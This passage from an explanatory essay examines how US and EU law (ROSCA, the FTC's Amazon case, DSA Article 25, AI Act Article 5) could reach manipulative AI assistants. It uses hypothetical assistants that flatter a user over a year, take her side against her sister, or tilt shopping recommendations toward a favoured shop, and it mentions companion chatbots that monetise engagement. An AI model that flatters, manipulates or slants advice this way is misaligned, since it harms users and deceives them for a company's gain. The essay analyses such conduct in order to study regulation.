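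The FTC also wrote a general rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before the cancellation requirement took effect, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC brought the Amazon and Uber cases under ROSCA and its general powers, so they don't depend on that rule. ROSCA still requires cancelling to be "simple", but without the rule's comparison with signing up, each case can become an argument about what "simple" means.

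### European rules on manipulation and accumulated harm

European law depends less on proof of loss. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it sold the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account.

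The article has two limits that matter for assistants. It covers online platforms, which publish users' content, so it may not reach a private conversation with a chatbot. It also does not apply to practices covered by the EU's older consumer and data-protection laws. Under the main consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the test is whether a practice is likely to cause an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. A paired test of an assistant's recommendations provides close to the evidence needed, particularly if an experiment also shows that people follow the recommendations.

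The AI Act applies to assistants more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to cause harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

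Recital 29, which explains the ban, includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", so "significant harm" may cover harm that is slight each time. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also list cumulative effects as a factor to consider, along with severity, scale, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. Recitals and guidelines help courts interpret the law but do not bind them as the articles do.

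These texts apply better to a year of flattery, where the harm accumulates in one person, than to a biased recommendation, which never costs anyone much. The ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that a $4 loss to each of a million users is significant harm to the group, though it's unclear whether a court would agree. The recital also exempts common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws, and a company would probably rely on that exemption.

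The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act cannot bind any company yet. In an earlier review, the Commission estimated that harmful practices online cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is about €18 per resident, too little for most people to notice or sue over.

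### Actions that concern assistants

Official action on assistants is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. These orders are for research and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They could still produce better evidence about diffuse harm than a lawsuit, because the FTC can put the same questions to several companies, including ones nobody has complained about.

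Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The complaint shows what the state thinks it can prove, but its claims remain allegations until a court rules on them or the company admits them.

Two cases that ended in decisions were decided on grounds easier to prove than slow harm. In one, Italy's data-protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages. The authority did not have to decide whether the app had made anyone dependent on it.

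The other case concerned a single wrong answer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot of the reply, the airline's website contradicted it, and he had lost about 650 Canadian dollars. A harm that one screenshot can show is relatively easy to prove. The woman whose assistant has sided with her against her sister for a year could produce 200 screenshots, but none would show a mistake like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

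### Proving a case without fixed screens

The FTC could show Judge Chun the pages of Amazon's checkout in order because large numbers of customers saw the same ones. A conversation with an assistant has no standard version. If the FTC showed a court one reply that pleads with a user to stay, the company could answer that it was a rare accident, and one transcript could not prove otherwise. The agency would need other records to answer the same questions:

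| Question for the court | Evidence about Prime | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What did customers see? | Images of each page | A random sample of logged conversations |
| What did the company want? | Memos and emails | The same, plus system instructions and training rewards |
| Did the design change behaviour? | Tests of clearer pages | A/B tests and holdout groups |
| Who lost money? | People who barely used Prime | Often impossible to tell |

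System instructions are the standing text that a company gives the model before a user's first message. An instruction to mention one shop whenever relevant would be equivalent to the orange button, because it would apply to every conversation. If there is no such instruction, the investigator could still run the model herself with the instructions and settings that the company used at the time. With access to the model, she could easily collect the roughly 1,680 answers per version needed to detect the tilt.

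The model at issue may no longer exist by the time an enforcement case ends. The FTC first demanded records from Amazon in March 2021 and settled four and a half years later, and an assistant could go through many versions in that time. The Amazon order requires the company to keep a digital copy of every enrolment and cancellation screen for five years, including what appears behind each link. A similar order for an assistant would have to cover each version of the model, its instructions and the results of its A/B tests. Keeping conversations would also help, but there are privacy reasons to delete them.

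In an American civil case, the FTC generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which is a different standard from the 5% significance level that researchers use. Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant favours the shop, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test result that is eight times as likely if the assistant favours the shop as if it is neutral would change the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, which would be enough in principle. A judge is unlikely to do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why an internal memo matters so much: it raises the initial 20%, so a modest statistical result can be enough to meet the standard.

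Refunds would be harder to arrange than in the Amazon case. Out of 100 shopping questions, the tilted assistant names the shop in 24 answers instead of 20, and nothing distinguishes the four extra recommendations from the other 20. If each of the four costs the buyer $2, the total loss is $8. Splitting that among all 24 buyers would give them 33 cents each, less than the cost of posting a cheque. A penalty based on the total would make more sense, but the FTC usually can't get a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices. It could get one from Amazon because it accused the company of violating ROSCA, and no comparable federal law covers slanted advice or flattery.

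### What the cases can't count

Enforcement cases show which practices regulators caught, but the number of cases is weak evidence of how common those practices are. Regulators would bring four cases if they caught 2% of 200 companies that obstruct cancellation, or 20% of 20 such companies. The Amazon settlement was only the third ROSCA case in which the FTC obtained a civil penalty, about 15 years after Congress passed the law, but that doesn't mean only three companies had broken it.

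Enforcement cases also arrive late. According to *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (EPIC, 2025), the American privacy group EPIC and its European partners drew attention to Amazon's design practices more than four years before the settlement. Iliad had already been in use for about five years when they did so.

The harms that reach court are also unrepresentative. They tend to involve money, because the law most readily counts its loss as injury, and subscriptions, because ROSCA spells out what a seller must do. They also tend to involve companies that kept good records. Much of the case against Amazon came from employees who had studied the problem and asked their superiors to fix it. If a company had never asked departing customers whether they had meant to join, and never tested a clearer page, the FTC would have had little evidence beyond the six clicks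 it took to cancel.

This gives companies a reason not to look for harm to users. The FTC alleged that when an Amazon manager raised the problem in an email to many colleagues, a vice-president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Developers of assistants could likewise decide not to measure whether their users feel worse after a year. A legal duty to measure this would remove that option and let regulators compare companies that have problems with companies that don't.
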